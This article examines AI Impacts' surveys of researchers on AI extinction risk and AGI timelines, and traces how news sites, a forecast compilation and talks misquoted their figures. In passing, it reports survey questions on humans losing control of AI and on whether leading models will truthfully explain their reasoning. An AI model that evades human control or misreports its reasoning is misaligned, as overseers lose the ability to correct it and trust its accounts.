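Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey. He said the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and drew attention away from more urgent problems. The survey did cover some of those problems. Of 1,345 people who rated eleven worrying scenarios, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. According to AI Impacts, half of all respondents saw these everyday risks before any mention of extinction.

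The article also mentioned that the organisation received funding from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a possible threat to human survival. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that her colleagues' views varied more than people think. AI Impacts has since added that money for such surveys is easy to find, so it has little reason to please any particular funder.

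Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored her own invitation and suspected that the people who replied would be more junior or especially keen to give their views.

AI Impacts reports that seniority had little effect on the answers. Of all respondents, 58% gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance, and the share was almost the same among researchers with more than 1,000 citations. It was lower among people with long careers, at 51% for those with ten or more years in their field and 48% for those with twenty or more. The median for the longest-serving researchers was therefore below 5%, which gives Mitchell's suspicion some support.

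The more serious suspicion is that people worried about AI were more likely to take part. AI Impacts' best evidence against this comes from asking respondents how much they had previously thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% called the subject a particular interest. Those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" are unlikely to have joined the survey because of it, and their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%.

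The results could also be skewed by people who declined to take part because they thought the subject foolish. AI Impacts cites a tiny informal poll suggesting that opinions of one kind or another might account for about 10% of refusals. If all of those people would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, and the other non-respondents would have answered like the participants, about 53% of everyone invited would still have given at least 5%, and the median would not change. Far more people would need to have declined for this reason to change the result, though the poll is too small to rule that out.

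So the 5% is probably a fair record of what the surveyed researchers would say if asked. Its accuracy as an estimate of the risk is less certain, because many of them had barely considered the question before. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher figures, but they may have thought about it more because they were already worried.

People are also bad at expressing small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and others in which members of the public gave estimates of AI extinction risk nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. AI Impacts doubts that its respondents made this mistake, because someone who meant a tiny chance would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. It also notes that, as far as Grace knows, the effect has been found only once.

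AI Impacts concedes that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading summary of its results. The direct questions combine extinction with permanent and severe disempowerment, and the "extremely bad" category is broader still. Some respondents' written comments mentioned dangers other than extinction, which AI Impacts takes as some evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the probability. No question in the series covers extinction alone, so the size of that part is unknown.

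## How articles and talks mix up the results

In 2025 two science news sites gave the wrong year for a forecast in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* reported that a study of 2,778 scientists suggested artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive "by 2040 at the latest". ZME Science wrote that 2,778 researchers had estimated a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2040. The survey's published estimate for a 50% chance is 2047.

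Live Science also turned an even chance into a deadline, although AI Impacts' aggregate forecast doesn't reach 90% until 2186.

### How 2040 got into the news

Both sites relied on forecasts compiled by AIMultiple, a technology research firm. Live Science credits an update that Cem Dilmegani, the firm's principal analyst, made on 18 February. ZME Science doesn't name the firm, but it repeats the compilation's total of 8,590 predictions.

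In the 2 May 2025 update of *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?*, Dilmegani wrote of the 2023 survey that HLMI "is estimated to occur until 2040". He seems to mean "by", since his entry for the 2022 survey gives a 50% chance that HLMI "will occur until 2059". But the 2023 entry leaves out the 50%. If the February wording was the same, a reporter who read only that entry could easily have thought 2040 was the latest possible year.

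It is harder to tell how 2040 got into the compilation. Someone at AIMultiple may have carried it over from the Müller–Bostrom survey, whose pooled median is 2040. An early 2024 version of the compilation, titled *When will singularity happen?*, already listed 2040 for Müller–Bostrom but had no entry yet for the 2023 survey. It also gave 2040 as the guess of Patrick Winston, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory.

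Alternatively, 2040 could come from the 2023 survey, since Grace and colleagues' separate forecast for the fixed-probabilities framing is also 2040. But AIMultiple would have had to skip the 2047 in the paper's abstract, pick a figure that the paper gives only to illustrate a framing effect, and convert it from 17 years to a date. The journal version came out months after the compilation gave the 2040 date, so AIMultiple would have needed the preprint or the survey's public data.

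A later version of the compilation slightly supports the idea that the 2040 date was carried over from Müller–Bostrom. Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity*, updated on 9 November 2026, cites AI Impacts' web page on the 2023 survey, and the text of that page gives 2047 and never 2040. This evidence is weak because AIMultiple may have changed its reference when it corrected the date. The date was certainly wrong, but a mix-up with Müller–Bostrom is only one possible cause.

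The November version gives the correct year, 2047, but a passage on forecasting methods still uses the old figure, with "a 50% probability by 2040" as an example of expert consensus.

### A range built from different questions

In May 2025 Dilmegani wrote that most surveys indicate a 50% probability of AGI "between 2040 and 2061". Live Science attributed this range to "an averaging of the data", but it looks more like a range from an early survey date to a late one. The 2040 date apparently came from the mistaken 2023 entry. When Dilmegani corrected that entry, the range became 2047 to 2061, although his Müller–Bostrom entry still started at 2040.

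The surveys behind the range asked about different achievements. The two projects used different versions of HLMI. The compilation also includes a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang, which asked when machines would surpass the median worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, and a 2018 survey by Ross Gruetzemacher, which asked about 99% of the tasks people do for pay. Half of Gruetzemacher's respondents expected this before 2068, which is outside the range. Dilmegani calls all of these achievements AGI or "singularity". Some of the 21-year gap between 2040 and 2061 is therefore due to differences in the questions, not disagreement among experts.

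AIMultiple quoted "When is AGI likely to happen?" as the question that participants in the Müller–Bostrom survey answered. Müller and Bostrom never asked that, and they deliberately left the term "artificial general intelligence" out of their question.

All three versions of the compilation also give 550 as the number of people who answered the Müller–Bostrom survey, when only 170 did. The mistake probably comes from the paper, where Müller and Bostrom describe inviting four groups "for a total of ca. 550 participants", meaning the people they contacted. The error also inflated the early 2024 page's headline figure of "1700 expert opinions" from five surveys. The five sample sizes listed there add up to 1,693, but with the right figure for Müller–Bostrom they add up to 1,313.

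That early AIMultiple page also mistook probabilities for shares of people, writing that 10% of participants thought AGI likely by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The median of 2022 means that about half of the respondents who named a year saw at least a 10% chance of HLMI by then. The 2025 version dropped this reading, but it changed Müller and Bostrom's "by 2040-50" to "between 2040 and 2050", which looks even more like a prediction for the 2040s.

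ZME Science described the larger total as the predictions of 8,590 "scientists, entrepreneurs, and AI researchers". According to the compilation's own figures, the total consists of 5,288 survey participants, 12 prominent individuals and 3,290 participants on Metaculus, a forecasting site that anyone can join. More than a third of the 8,590 may therefore be members of the public rather than experts.

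ZME Science added that just a decade earlier many researchers had believed AGI was a century away. Neither project's HLMI date supports this, since the Müller–Bostrom median was under 30 years away and the 2016 AI Impacts date was 45 years away. The century may come from the 2016 date for the full automation of labor (FAOL), which was about 120 years away, but the article gives no source.

### Wrong names and wrong years

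*AGI Predicted Dates*, a page on a course website, reproduces a table generated by ChatGPT that gives the 50% date from AI Impacts' 2022 survey as 2040. The actual date was 2060. The source of the error is unclear, because 2040 matches both the Müller and Bostrom survey and a forecast that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra updated in 2022.

Another row of the same table definitely misattributes a result, listing a better than even chance of AGI between 2040 and 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075 as the result of AIMultiple's 8,590 predictions. Those are the Müller–Bostrom results as the compilation words them, so the table presents the answers of 170 people as the view of thousands. A second table on the page, from OpenAI's Deep Research tool, contradicts the first by giving 2047 for the 2023 AI Impacts survey and 2059 for the previous one.

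AI Impacts has a page about the older survey, titled *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*. A reader who finds the 2040 date there could easily cite AI Impacts as its source, though there is no documented case of anyone doing so.

The page contains two errors. It gives the TOP100 dates as 2022, 2040 and 2075 instead of 2024, 2050 and 2070, the same mistake as in AI Impacts' table of surveys. On this page, the wrong dates match the "Combined" row directly below, so someone probably copied the wrong line. The page also gives the response rate for the PT-AI conference group as 43%, but 43 is the number of people who replied. The rate was 49%.

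A report can also quote the numbers correctly but misdate the survey. *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, published by the business news site PYMNTS in October 2025, said that researchers had released the survey "this month". The journal had just published the paper, but the answers were two years old. The article never mentions when the respondents answered, so readers would naturally assume that 2047 was researchers' forecast as of autumn 2025.

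PYMNTS also wrongly attributes the much later date for full automation to a lag between technical feasibility and social change, when AI Impacts told respondents to both questions to consider feasibility, not adoption. PYMNTS then reports that only 5% of researchers believed leading AI models would truthfully explain their reasoning by 2028. In AI Impacts' results, 5% is the share who called this "very likely", and another 15% called it "likely".

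### What the talks got right and wrong

Bostrom cited his survey with Müller in a 2015 TED talk, transcribed in Amara's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*. He said the median answer for a 50% probability was "2040 or 2050", depending on which group of experts they asked. This is accurate, and clearer than the "2040-2050" in their abstract, because he explained why there are two years.

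His description of the question was looser. He defined human-level intelligence as the ability to do "almost any job" at least as well as an adult human, whereas the definition in the questionnaire was the ability to do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical human. "Almost any" is a higher bar than "most", so his wording makes the survey's definition sound closer to the AI Impacts one than it was. He also described the respondents as some of the world's leading AI experts, which best fits the TOP100 group, whose median was the later of the two dates.

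In the next retelling, a Future of Life Institute post titled *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Haas (2015) wrote that Bostrom "posits we will hit ASI by 2040 or 2050". Haas replaced the level of AI in the survey question with artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is far more advanced, left out the 50% probability, and presented a survey result as Bostrom's own prediction.

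This mistake is easy to make because Bostrom himself sometimes used the survey's human-level date when talking about superintelligence. In Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, the interviewer asks how long we have before a machine becomes superintelligent. Bostrom replies that nobody knows, then gives the survey's median date for human-level machine intelligence, which he puts at mid-century.

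The best-known risk figure from a talk comes from AI Impacts, not from Müller and Bostrom. In their 2023 talk *The AI Dilemma*, Harris and Raskin, the founders of the Center for Humane Technology, said that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance "that humans go extinct from our inability to control AI". They did not name a survey, but the wording matches AI Impacts' 2022 question about losing control of AI, for which the median answer was 10%.

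The claim leaves out that the question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment. Harris and Raskin also cited the more alarming of two similar questions; the general one had a median of 5%. They then compared the researchers to engineers who think a plane has a 10% chance of crashing. But aircraft engineers can estimate safety from tests and crash records, and AI Impacts' respondents had no such data for a machine that doesn't exist.

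The two speakers used a different question when NBC's Lester Holt interviewed them. In the part of the interview quoted in *Video Link*, a forum post, Holt says that nearly half of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad outcome like human extinction". This fits the 48% who gave that answer to the 2022 question about the long-run effects of HLMI. Raskin then makes the same plane comparison and rounds the share up to 50%. Because both claims come from the same survey, someone checking the first could easily find the question behind the second and think the speakers had misquoted the survey.

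A limited search found no article or talk that credits AI Impacts with "2040–2050" or "one in three", or Bostrom with the 5% median. Such cases may well exist, and the examples in this section cannot show how common the confusion is.

### Why the surveys are easy to confuse

The shared HLMI label is probably the biggest cause, since a writer can see the same term in both surveys and not notice that the definitions differ. Bostrom's questionnaire used "high-level machine intelligence", but in his TED talk he called it "human-level machine intelligence", which has the same initials. AI Impacts' page on the poll also uses the "human-level" version, in quotation marks, as though the participants had seen it. Many articles replace both phrases with "AGI", so readers can't tell which definition the respondents had in mind.

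Both projects' ties to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) add to the confusion. In its list of surveys, AI Impacts starts the labels for all four Müller–Bostrom groups with "FHI". The 2023 AI Impacts survey also had an author from Oxford's computer science department, and PYMNTS credits the university in the first sentence of its article. "The Oxford survey" could therefore mean either project.

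The year 2016 is also ambiguous, because Müller and Bostrom's chapter was published that year and the first AI Impacts survey took place that year. Dilmegani dates the fieldwork for that AI Impacts survey to May 2017, about a year too late.

### Tracing a quoted figure

The number of respondents is often the best clue to which survey a figure came from. A count of 170 (or, mistakenly, 550) points to Müller–Bostrom, while 352, 738 or 2,778 points to AI Impacts. If an article doesn't give the number of respondents, the figure itself usually narrows down the possible sources.

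| Figure as quoted | Most likely source | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 or 2040–2050, often with 90% by 2075 | Müller–Bostrom | The answers date from 2012–13 and concern "most human professions" |
| 2040, from 2,778 researchers | AI Impacts 2023, misquoted | The published 50% date is 2047 |
| 2047 | AI Impacts 2023, HLMI | The answers date from October 2023, whatever the article's date |
| 2059 or 2060 | AI Impacts 2022, HLMI | Some articles also give 2060 for the 2016 survey, whose date is 2061 |
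| 2116, 2136 or 2164 | AI Impacts 2023, 2016 or 2022, FAOL | The same survey has a much earlier date for HLMI |
| "One in three" or 31% | Müller–Bostrom | It combines two bad outcomes; the AI Impacts 2022 means also add up to 31% |
| 18% | Müller–Bostrom | It is a mean, so compare it with other means |
| 5% | AI Impacts 2016, 2022 or 2023 | It is a median probability, not a share of researchers |
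| Half of researchers see a 10% risk | AI Impacts 2022 or 2023 | The wording shows which risk question it comes from |
| 38% to 51% | AI Impacts 2023 | It is the share who gave at least a 10% chance, across four questions |
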